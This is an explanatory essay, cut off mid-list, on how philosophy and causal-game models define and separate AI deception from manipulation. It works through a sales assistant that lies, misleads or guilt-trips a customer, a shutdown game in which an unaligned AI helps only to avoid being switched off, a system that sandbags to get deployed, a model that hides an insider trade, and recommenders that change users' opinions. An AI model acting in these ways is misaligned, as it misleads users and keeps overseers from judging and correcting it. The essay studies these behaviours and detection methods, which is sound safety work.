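# Cases that separate AI deception from AI manipulation

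## What deception, manipulation and causal models are

Deception and manipulation are ways of influencing people without force. Philosophers usually define deception by the false belief it produces, and manipulation by how it affects someone's reasoning or choice. One act can do both, so definitions of either tend to seem adequate until someone tests them on an unusual case. The difference matters in practice for AI systems that advise people or sell to them, because a system trained not to deceive may still manipulate.

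Suppose a shop trains an AI sales assistant to sell as much as it can, and a customer asks it about a cordless vacuum cleaner for her mother. The assistant has access to the shop's repair records, which show that the battery usually fails after about a year. In one version of the conversation, the assistant says the battery lasts five years. In a second, it says truthfully that the motor has a ten-year guarantee and that hardly anyone returns the model in the first month. It doesn't mention the battery, and the customer concludes that the vacuum will last. In a third, it tells her plainly about the battery, then asks whether she is really going to quibble over a vacuum cleaner after everything her mother did for her. She realizes the assistant is trying to make her feel guilty, but she feels guilty anyway and buys it.

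It is easy to call the lie deception and the guilt trip manipulation. It is harder to classify the selective account, or to decide whether the lie is also manipulation.

### Deception, lying and misleading

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The person must actually form the false belief, so if the customer doesn't believe the five-year claim, the assistant has only tried to deceive her. The deceiver must also cause the belief intentionally. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul without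 deceiving him, because she didn't intend to give him a false belief.

Thomas Carson's definition, which Cohen (2018) quotes in *Manipulation and Deception* as typical of the field, differs in two places. Carson says that S deceives T if and only if S intentionally causes T to believe something false, or to go on believing it, and S does not believe it to be true. This includes intentionally sustaining a false belief that T already holds. It also includes cases where the deceiver has no view either way, as when someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe persuades a walker that it is, and the bridge is in fact unsafe. The second difference matters for software because a sales assistant might produce whatever sentence sells best without having anything that amounts to a belief about batteries. Carson's clause still covers that case, while the stricter one does not.

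Mahon's own definition adds the condition that the false belief must rest on evidence the deceiver brought about. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain so that Ben believes there are vampires in England, Andrew has not deceived him. But if Andrew writes a book that purports to prove there are vampires in England, and Ben reads it and is convinced, Andrew has deceived him. So even a definition of deception based on the false belief it produces can also depend on how that belief arose.

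Lying differs from deceiving. On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be believed, or even be false, to count as a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking this is untrue. The comrade happens to be there, so Ibbieta lied but deceived nobody about where the man was. Some philosophers, including Carson, also drop the requirement that the speaker intend to be believed. On their view, a student can lie by flatly denying cheating to a dean who knows the student cheated, because the dean punishes only those who confess.

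Deception does not require a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary, who went on a date with Valentino the night before, answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it carries a false implicature, because any competent hearer would infer from it that she has not seen him. Most definitions class this as misleading rather than lying, though a few philosophers, such as Jörg Meibauer, call it a lie. If John believes what Mary wanted him to believe, she has deceived him under any of the definitions above.

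Like Mary's answer, the selective sales talk can deceive without containing a lie. It deceives the customer if the assistant kept quiet about the battery so that she would conclude that the machine would last. If she had drawn no conclusion about its lifespan, she would only have been ignorant, which Mahon distinguishes from being mistaken.

### Manipulation

Manipulation has no comparable traditional definition. Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) starts with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and does not want to coerce her. He has ten other tactics available, including charming her, exaggerating, nagging, sulking and making her doubt her own judgment. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they share. Dressing up for a job interview is neither coercion nor rational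 persuasion, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulative, so manipulation cannot be defined simply as influence that is neither. Most accounts fall into three families.

On the first account, manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes the viewer buy a Coke without deliberating. Taken literally, this account is too narrow, since none of Irving's ten tactics bypasses Tonya's deliberation entirely. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers many more cases, but it excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Broadening the definition to any non-rational influence would also count graphic photographs of the dangers of smoking and most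 appeals to the Golden Rule as manipulation.

Iago is the model for trickery accounts of manipulation. He gives Othello false beliefs, but also groundless suspicions and disproportionate jealousy. Generalising from such cases, Noggle argued in a 1996 paper that beliefs, desires and emotions are each subject to norms, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those norms. A belief falls short when it is false, an emotion when it does not suit the situation, and attention when it is focused on things that hardly matter to the choice. On this view, deception is a special case of manipulation. Supporters disagree about whether the influencer must regard the induced state as faulty or the state must actually be faulty.

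The third family treats manipulation as pressure, stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is best, but takes it to stay on good terms. Nobody has tricked the patient. The usual claim is only that such pressure is enough to count as manipulation, and few philosophers think that all manipulation works this way.

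Applied to the vacuum cleaner, these accounts come apart quickly:

| | Deception (Carson) | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the battery | Yes, if she believes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selective true account | Yes, if she draws the intended conclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open guilt trip | No | No, she sees it | Only if the guilt is unwarranted | Yes, if guilt is the price of refusing |

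Guilt trips are hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them as trickery, on the grounds that they induce inappropriate or excessive guilt. But when a mother guilt-trips a daughter who owes her a good deal, the daughter's guilt is not obviously a mistake.

Some philosophers respond by joining the accounts with an "or". In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This definition fits the examples but doesn't explain why one word covers both. Noggle more recently proposed that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, so that pressure and trickery both operate through a mistake. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen each argue that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the word. Anyone who says that an AI system manipulates its users therefore has to say which account they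 mean, because the guilt trip is a clear case of manipulation under one account but doesn't count as manipulation under another.

### What a false belief shows and what the route shows

These definitions rest on two criteria. The first is whether the influence left the target with a false belief. The second is whether it affected the target's choice through their weighing of reasons, or by bypassing or impairing that weighing. According to Cohen, deception gives the target's judgment bad content without changing how that judgment works, while manipulation interferes with how it works.

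Most everyday cases don't help in choosing between the two criteria. Suppose the assistant falsely announces that a sale ends in sixty seconds, and the customer panics and pays. She has a false belief and has also stopped thinking, so the assistant is at fault under a definition based on either criterion, and the case doesn't favour one over the other. An accurate comparison of five vacuum cleaners doesn't help either, because it is acceptable under both. A test needs a case that meets only one criterion, such as a lie that the customer weighs calmly and sensibly, or a guilt trip that leaves her with no false belief.

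Even then, the test is only as reliable as our verdict on the case. If an open guilt trip is clearly manipulation, then any definition of manipulation that requires a false belief is wrong. But if competent speakers disagree about the case, it may show only that the word is imprecise. They do disagree. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, finds defenders of both views in the title and rejects both.

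### Causal graphs

The two criteria concern what caused a belief and the path by which a message changed a decision. Causal graphs can express such causal claims exactly. A graph consists of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that changing A, with the other variables held fixed, can change B. The arrows never form a loop.

*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, a post by Lewis Hammond, Tom Everitt and five co-authors, uses a lawn as its example. Its owner, Mr Jones, has a sprinkler, and three variables describe the situation:

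- Rain is a **chance variable**. Nature sets it, and it rains with probability 0.3.
- The sprinkler is a **decision variable**. Mr Jones sets it to on or off.
- The greenness of the grass is a **utility variable**, the thing Mr Jones wants as much of as possible. The grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and not otherwise.

Arrows run from rain to grass and from sprinkler to grass. A third arrow, from rain to sprinkler, means that Mr Jones sees the weather before he decides whether to run the sprinkler. An arrow from a variable to a decision is called an information link, and if there is no link, the agent has to choose without seeing that variable. A policy is a rule that sets what the agent does for each possible observation. Mr Jones's best policy is to run the sprinkler when the weather is dry. If he also leaves it off when the weather is wet, the grass is always green.

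An intervention replaces the rule that sets one variable and leaves the other rules as they are. Its effect can be quite different from that of an observation. A neighbour who sees that the sprinkler is off can infer that it is raining, and so that the grass will be green, with probability 1. If the neighbour instead jams the sprinkler so that it stays off, the weather doesn't change, and the grass will be green with probability 0.3. Distinguishing these two cases requires the model's arrows, not just a table of how often each combination occurs.

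It also matters whether the agent knows about an intervention in time to respond. If Mr Jones learns beforehand that the grass will be green whatever he does, he no longer has a reason to run the sprinkler. Causal definitions of intention use this kind of reaction.

### Games with a sender and a target

Influence takes at least two agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the graphs to multiple agents by giving each one its own decision and utility variables. In the version called a structural causal game, all randomness comes from background variables. Once those and everyone's policies are fixed, every other variable has one value, so we can ask what a particular customer would have done had the assistant written something else. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of an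 agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

An example from Hammond and colleagues shows how a missing arrow leaves room for influence. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system receives information about the degree but not the temperament, so the graph has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Suppose the firm hires only graduates. Even a lazy worker then does better with a degree, since 5 − 2 is more than 0, so everyone goes to university and the degree carries no information about temperament. If p is the probability that the worker is hard-working,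 hiring brings the firm 3p − 2(1 − p) on average and rejecting brings it −p, so the firm is still right to hire whenever p is above one third. In that case neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

The vacuum cleaner example can be modelled as a similar game. The state of the battery is a chance variable. The assistant is the sender, S, and decides what to write. The customer is the target, T, and decides whether to buy. One information link runs from the battery to the message and another from the message to the purchase, but none runs from the battery to the purchase, because the customer cannot inspect the battery. The lie, the selective account and the guilt trip are three policies for S on the same graph.

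With that structure, a modeller can ask whether the customer acts as if the battery were good when it is not, but can't tell how the message influenced her, because the single arrow from message to purchase covers the effects of both argument and guilt. To tell these apart, the modeller has to add a variable for her guilt, or replace her decision rule with one that responds only to facts about the machine, and see whether she would still have bought.

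Whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions is disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents have them, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality. Investigators can avoid settling this dispute by using definitions that refer only to what a system does and would do if circumstances changed. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer their definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* partly for this reason. Such definitions still require behaviour to examine. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model only converses, and contradicts itself, it is unclear what evidence should determine which of its statements reflects a belief.

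## A causal-model definition of deception

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors translated the traditional definition of deceiving into the language of causal games. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ when

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

A proposition here is any true-or-false claim about the variables in the graph, such as "the battery is good". The definition is worded much like Carson's. Like his, it requires no lie, and a sender with no view about φ can still be a deceiver. But S has to intentionally cause the *decision*, rather than the *belief* as in Carson's definition, and the belief only has to be present. This makes the definition easier to apply, because an observer can see a decision, but it also causes most of the definition's problems.

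### Belief as acceptance

The account defines belief in terms of behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, call this attitude "acceptance" and describe it as acting as though one were certain.

To apply the test to the customer buying a vacuum cleaner, a modeller adds the missing information link from the battery to the purchase and works out what the customer would do if she could see the repair records. Suppose she would buy if the record were good and refuse if it were bad. If she buys without seeing any record, she accepts that the battery is good.

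If she would buy either way, perhaps because no other model fits her mother's cupboard, her behaviour reveals no belief about the battery, so the definition doesn't count her as having one. If the assistant lies about the battery and she believes the lie, Carson would say the assistant has deceived her, but under this definition it hasn't.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* uses a similar account of belief, taken from Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. On a rival view, a believer needs some internal structure that reflects the proposition, such as a sentence in a language of thought. If that view is right, the customer could have a belief about the battery that never affects what she does.

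Someone can also accept a proposition without being confident in it. A person who takes an umbrella because there is a 30% chance of rain would also take it if she knew it would rain, and would leave it at home if she knew it would stay dry. By the test, she accepts that it will rain, although she thinks it probably won't, so she counts as having had a false belief if the day stays dry.

### Intending an outcome

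Ward and colleagues (2024) build up a definition of intention in three steps, starting with a simple test. An agent intends an action to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage standing would be just as good for him, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still prefer to start the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

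The simple test goes wrong when someone acts for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because it helps people, makes her look good and earns a tax deduction, and no one of these would be enough to make her give. Guaranteeing just one of them may not persuade her to keep her money, so the test can miss all three. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the modeller to guarantee a set of outcomes together, provided that no smaller set would change her decision. Giving also puts Alice on the charity's mailing list, but she would keep her money without a guarantee of that outcome if the other three were guaranteed, so she doesn't intend it.

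The last refinement concerns outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields, but sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted without having intentionally caused it. So the modeller guarantees the outcome only in certain settings, where a setting is one way all the chance events could turn out. The set of settings must also be as small as possible.

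In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π, and π̂ is a reference policy that it could have followed instead. Write EU for the agent's expected utility. The agent intentionally causes the value of a variable in a setting if the variable belongs to a set Y, and the setting to a set W, such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y held in the settings W at the values it takes under π)

and no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality. (Strictly, each variable in Y has its own set of settings.) It follows that an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it can't affect, or one that makes no difference to its utility. The graph must contain a path from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to its utility. Necessary steps on the way to a goal count as intended too. A robot that has to acquire beans in order to fetch coffee intends to acquire the beans.

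The graph in this definition represents the world as the agent believes it to be. For example, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. In Louis's graph, the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people, so under this definition he didn't intentionally cause the death.

An AI system's internal model of its situation is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, based on whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed in the real environment. They told GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to get a user to say "banana". GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation when the user said the word unprompted, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead. The two versions of the definition agree if the agent responds optimally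 to every change and switches policy only for a strict gain.

That assumption can fail for real models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the mention of C-4 changed how GPT-4 interpreted the request, or how much weight it put on avoiding harm.

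Intention on its own doesn't amount to deception. The same paper describes a recommender that intentionally keeps a user watching by showing addictive programmes, which doesn't require a false belief.

### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues apply the whole definition to a small game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S earns 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

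Suppose T attacks whenever S retreats and never when S defends. An honest S would defend when strong and retreat when weak. The table compares this policy with always defending.

| S's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

S's other two policies do much worse. Always retreating earns 0.1 on average, and retreating only when strong earns 0.2. S therefore always defends, so T learns nothing from seeing a defence and stays 90% confident that S is strong. Holding back earns T 0.9 on average and attacking earns 0.1, so T holds back. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

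The test for intention compares S's policy of always defending with a reference policy, here honesty. Without any guarantee, S prefers always defending, which earns 2.9, to honesty, which earns 2.8. If the modeller guarantees that T won't attack, honesty earns 3.0, so S's reason for not being honest was that T might attack. S therefore intends the non-attack. The minimal set of settings that needs the guarantee contains only the one where S is weak. Guaranteeing the non-attack there is enough to raise honesty to 3.0, since T wouldn't attack a strong S anyway. So S intentionally causes T to hold back only in the weak setting, which is also the only one where T can be wrong about S's strength.

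T does have a false belief in that setting. T holds back, as it would if it had observed that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. So T accepts that S is strong, even though S is weak.

The last condition is that S does not believe the proposition that T falsely accepts, which is "S is strong". Sahbane and colleagues name the wrong value here, writing that S does not believe it is weak. The condition still holds. S defends regardless of what it observes, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength, and under the acceptance test it has no belief about its strength. A weak S that knows it is weak therefore passes in the same way as an S that has never found out.

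The definition makes it easy to count as a deceiver. Suppose the shop's records wrongly say the battery lasts five years, and the assistant tells the customer so, but would have said the same whatever the records showed. Most people would probably call this a mistake, or carelessness about the truth, but the definition treats the assistant as not believing its statement, because nothing it does depends on whether the statement is true.

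Since the conditions refer only to behaviour, a program can check them. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that goes through every setting of a game, and they used it as a shield during training, so that an agent kept its old, safe policy if the newly learned one was deceptive. In the war game, the shielded agent learned the honest policy, as did an agent trained with its influence on T removed from the graph. In a second game, S could earn reward only by influencing T's guess at a hidden number. S earned some reward when T guessed right, but one time in ten it could earn more from a particular wrong guess. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly, while the other agent learned nothing. The games were tiny, and shielding needs a full model of the game and a safe policy to start from.

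### Incentives to deceive

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an earlier definition that doesn't attribute beliefs or intentions to anyone. It defines incentives at an equilibrium. S has an incentive to influence T's decision if a policy that is worse for S would have led T, responding as well as it could, to decide differently. S has an incentive to *signal* a hidden variable if this influence would disappear once T could observe the variable. S has an incentive to *deceive* T about the variable if, in addition, T would act differently after observing it.

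The main example is a shutdown game. An AI system, S, is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or unaligned, and only S knows which. S either helps humans or refuses to, and then a human, T, decides whether to shut it down. T gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one running, and loses 1 for the opposite. S gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if T shuts it down. It also gains 1 for doing what its type prefers (helping if aligned, refusing if unaligned) and loses 1 for the opposite.

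If T shuts down any system that refuses to help, an unaligned S earns −1 + 10 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing. An aligned S earns 11 by helping. So S always helps, for an average of 10, and T never shuts it down. If S instead helped only when aligned, it would average 1, and T would shut it down half the time. S therefore has an incentive to influence T. If T could see S's type, S would lose that influence, because T would shut down exactly the unaligned systems whatever S did. Since T instead never shuts S down, S has an incentive to deceive T about its alignment.

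The later definition also classifies this as deception. If its survival were guaranteed, S would act on its type, because that would earn it 11 rather than the 10 it earns by always helping. S therefore intends to stay on. T leaves an unaligned S running, as it would if it had observed that S was aligned, but T would have shut S down if it had observed that S was unaligned. T therefore believes that S is aligned, by the acceptance test. S helps regardless of its type, so by the same test S does not believe that it is aligned.

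But T is only 50% confident that S is aligned. Both types help, so T learns nothing from the help, and T's equilibrium policy takes this into account. Leaving S on earns T an average of 0, as would shutting it down or tossing a coin. T has no idea whether S is aligned, so it is a stretch to say that T falsely believes it is. Mahon would say that S has kept T ignorant. T does lose by this, since T would earn 1 every time if S acted on its type, but ignorance can cause a loss without any false belief.

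The same doubt applies to the war game, where T's 90% confidence is what T started with. That case looks more like deception only because 90% is closer to what people usually mean by belief. A stricter definition could require T's confidence to pass some threshold, but the modeller would then have to represent that confidence separately, which the behavioural test was meant to avoid.

The two definitions differ on whether deception can be a side effect. In another example from the 2022 paper, an AI system knows whether a diamond is still in a vault, and it earns a reward for predicting the diamond's location in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. The human has to guess, and often guesses wrong. Under the 2022 definition, the system has an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from the human's mistake. Under the later definition, it doesn't deceive anyone, because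 the graph contains no path from the human's guess to the system's utility, so the system can't intend the guess. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli anticipated this and suggested using a causal notion of intention to separate intentional from unintentional deception. The 2022 definition also covers withholding a report that the sender has never read.

### Profiting from a mistake the sender didn't make

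The later definition doesn't require S to have caused T's false belief. Suppose a shop sells two vacuum cleaners with the same battery, its own brand and a rival's. The assistant earns 10 for selling the shop's brand and 4 for selling the rival's. It has never seen the repair records and would sell just as hard if it had. The battery is good with probability 0.9, and the customer believes it is good. She would buy the rival's vacuum if left alone, but the assistant offers her a voucher for the shop's brand, which costs the assistant nothing, and she buys that one. The battery turns out to be bad, and she would have bought neither vacuum if she had known.

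The assistant intends the customer to choose the shop's brand. Without the voucher it would earn 4, but if the modeller guaranteed her choice whether the battery was good or bad, it would earn 10, the same as it earns by offering the voucher. Guaranteeing her choice only when the battery is good would raise the average to 9.4, so the minimal set must include the setting where the battery is bad. The customer accepts that the battery is good, but it isn't. The assistant doesn't accept that the battery is good, because it would offer the voucher whatever the battery was like. It therefore meets all three conditions for deceiving her about the battery, even though the voucher is genuine and has nothing to do with batteries.

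That verdict is clearly wrong. The obvious repair is to require that S's policy made a difference to the belief, meaning that T would not have accepted φ if S had followed some reference policy. The assistant would then not count as a deceiver, because the customer would have relied on the battery even without the voucher. The weak S in the war game still would, because T would have seen the retreat and attacked if S had been honest.

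With this repair, the verdict depends heavily on the choice of reference policy. If the war game's reference policy hides S's action, T falls back on its 90% confidence and still holds back. Always defending then makes no difference to T's belief, so S no longer counts as a deceiver. Comparing S with an honest S avoids this problem and fits Carson's clause about causing someone to *persist* in a false belief. But it also means that silence could count as deception when the sender knows the truth and could have told T. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) discusses a formal definition that distinguishes bringing something about from letting it be the case, with a separate operator for each. A simple difference-making test also fails to count a liar as a deceiver when the lie repeats what the customer has already read in a leaflet.

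Inferring beliefs from behaviour can also make a change in incentives look like a change in belief. In a variant of the example, the customer would buy neither machine without the voucher, even if she knew the battery was good. Her choice wouldn't depend on the battery, so the test would find no belief about it. With the voucher, her choice does depend on the battery, and the test finds that she accepts it is good. Her opinion of the battery hasn't changed, yet by this measure the voucher gave her a false belief. To avoid this error, the modeller has to add a separate variable for what she thinks about the battery and check whether the voucher changes it.

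The 2022 definition handles the voucher case better. If the customer could see the battery's condition, the voucher would still steer her between the two brands whenever the battery was good, so the assistant has no incentive to signal the battery's condition or to deceive her about it. But by the same reasoning, an assistant that offers the voucher and also lies about the battery would not count as deceptive, because the voucher would still influence her even if she knew the truth. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that they can't separate signalling from other influence when one policy does both, at least without modelling beliefs explicitly.

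Ordinary causal games also assume that every player starts with the same correct beliefs about the world and about one another, as Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. The customer's mistake about the battery can then only be a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. The model can't represent someone who is 90% confident of something that has a 10% chance of being true. Foxabbott and colleagues extend the games so that each player can have its own, possibly wrong, beliefs about the game and about what the others believe.

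In their example, a human is testing whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, but the system thinks the human is checking for dangerous capabilities and can't see them directly. A highly capable system therefore pretends to be weak in order to get deployed. The human can see what it is capable of and declines to deploy it. The system tried to deceive the human and failed, which a model can show only if it represents both the human's and the system's views of the test.

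### Misleading someone by accident

The second objection concerns a sender who does cause the false belief, but unintentionally. In Cohen's example, Paul tries to make Mary like him, and his actions lead her to form some false beliefs that he didn't intend. Cohen says that Paul has manipulated Mary without deceiving her, because Cohen, like most philosophers, thinks deception requires an intention to produce the false belief.

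Cohen leaves the details open, so suppose that Paul charms Mary into having dinner with him, and his warmth makes her think he plans to stay in town. In fact he is leaving in a month. It never occurs to him that she might care, but she would have turned him down if she had known.

Paul intentionally causes Mary's decision to come to dinner, because he wouldn't have gone to the trouble if she had been certain to come anyway. She accepts that he is staying, which is false, and he doesn't believe it himself. So Paul deceives Mary according to the definition, even though he misled her by accident while trying to get her to dinner. Starace and colleagues say that the intention condition excludes accidental misleading, but it does so only when the sender also wasn't trying to bring about the decision.

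Requiring the sender to cause the belief doesn't help, since Paul's charm did cause it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses roughly this kind of definition, counting an AI system as deceptive if its signals lead the receiver to form incorrect beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, whether or not it has intentions. An AI system that behaved like Paul would therefore be deceptive. This definition may be reasonable for a survey of risks, since Mary is equally misled either way, but it abandons the traditional one.

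To exclude Paul, the definition must require that S intends T's false belief, as an end or as a means. Whether Paul meets this condition depends on whose causal graph the modeller uses. On the graph of the real situation, Mary comes to dinner only if she likes Paul and thinks he is staying, so her false belief is a necessary step towards the dinner. Necessary steps count as intended, so Paul would intend the belief. On Paul's own graph, the belief plays no part, and he intends only that she like him. He is in the same position as Louis, who didn't know who the pedestrian was.

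Behaviour can sometimes reveal which causal model an agent is using. If Paul learned that Mary already liked him, he would stop trying. A more calculating man, who knew that she wouldn't go out with someone about to leave, would keep trying until she also thought he was staying.

The table shows how the definitions classify the cases so far. The last two columns each add one requirement to the three conditions.

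| Case | 2022 incentive to deceive | Three conditions | Plus: S's policy changes the belief | Plus: S intends the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak S in the war game | Yes | Yes | Yes, compared with an honest S | Yes |
| Unreadable prediction about the diamond | Yes | No | No | No |
| Voucher | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paul's charm | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column comes closest to what philosophers mean by deception, but it is also the hardest to apply to an AI system. In the bare war game, the modeller can't distinguish intending to cause T's belief from intending to cause T's decision, because the graph has no variable for the belief. Even if the graph had one, someone would still have to find out whether the system chooses its words for their effect on the listener's beliefs.

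In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes ways to test for deceit, which he defines as misrepresenting information that the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. He starts with a machine that flips one coin to fill in whether it will trade on inside information and another to fill in whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but the two flips are independent, so the concealment has nothing to do with what the user would come to believe.

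To test a language model for deception, Shkolnikov compares two false reports: denying an illegal trade that the model made, which protects its profits, and admitting to a trade that it didn't make, which gains it nothing. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading affects its choice. He looks at how the model scores the possible answers before it picks one, because random sampling can produce a false answer that the model scored low. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, he found that some behaviour looked deceptive but lacked the corresponding mechanism. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured the deceptive answer.

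A similar test would work on the sales assistant. If a customer begins by saying she has heard the battery lasts for years, and the assistant then drops its usual line about five years of battery life, the line was probably there to produce the belief. If the assistant repeats the line to everyone, whatever they already think, the test gives no evidence that it intends anyone to believe it. Training that rewarded sentences followed by sales could produce such a system. The line would still sell vacuum cleaners by giving people a false belief, but a definition that requires S to intend the belief could fail to count the system as deceptive.

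## Causal definitions of manipulation

Formal work on manipulation is well behind formal work on deception. A program can check Ward's three conditions for deception in a small game, but nobody seems to have published an equally complete definition of manipulation in causal games. Researchers have given an exact account of one component, a system's incentive to change a person, and several verbal definitions that use or respond to that account.

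Recent work hasn't closed the gap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) groups lies, emotional manipulation, pressure and misleading truths into one type of persuasion, and notes that some researchers call this type "manipulation" while others use the word differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) sorts influence between AI agents into persuasion, deception and coercion by how each affects the target's decision. All three papers give their definitions in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

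### Incentives to change a person

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender that chooses which posts to show a user and earns a reward for clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to find posts that suit the user's opinions, and don't want it to change the opinions to suit the posts.

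Everitt and colleagues separate these two effects with a nested counterfactual, in which the result of one imagined change is fed into another. If the system shows political posts, for example, the modeller works out what opinions the user would have had after seeing apolitical posts, and then how often the user would click on the political posts if they held those opinions. The posts are the same as before, so any change in clicks must be due to the opinions.

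The same calculation can separate the effect of guilt from the effect of argument in the vacuum cleaner shop, once the graph has a variable for the customer's guilt. Suppose she hears only the plain account of the battery, but feels as guilty as she would have after the guilt trip. If she buys the vacuum, and wouldn't have bought it with her usual guilt, then the guilt made the difference.

An **instrumental control incentive** is an incentive to affect a variable as a means to something else. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a first approximation of when a system has one. Let U be the system's utility, and let X_d be the value that a variable X would take if the system made decision d. If setting X to X_d would change U for some d, the system can gain from controlling X, or lose from being unable to control it.

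Another test uses only the graph. *MONA* (2025) restates the theorem that a graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility variable. Such a path shows that the incentive is possible, but whether the system has it depends on the functions that connect the variables.

Ward and colleagues distinguish intention to cause an outcome from a control incentive, although both require the same kind of path. Intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over the variable. A system can therefore have a control incentive and never act on it.

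### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew the causal graph for a news recommender that learns from rewards. At each step the system receives a record of recent clicks, recommends an article, and gets a reward that depends on how the record changes. These variables alone leave out why people click. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The system's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

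Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the user's hidden interests, with an arrow to the next clicks. They also add an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, since reading can change what interests people. There are now two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → clicks → reward
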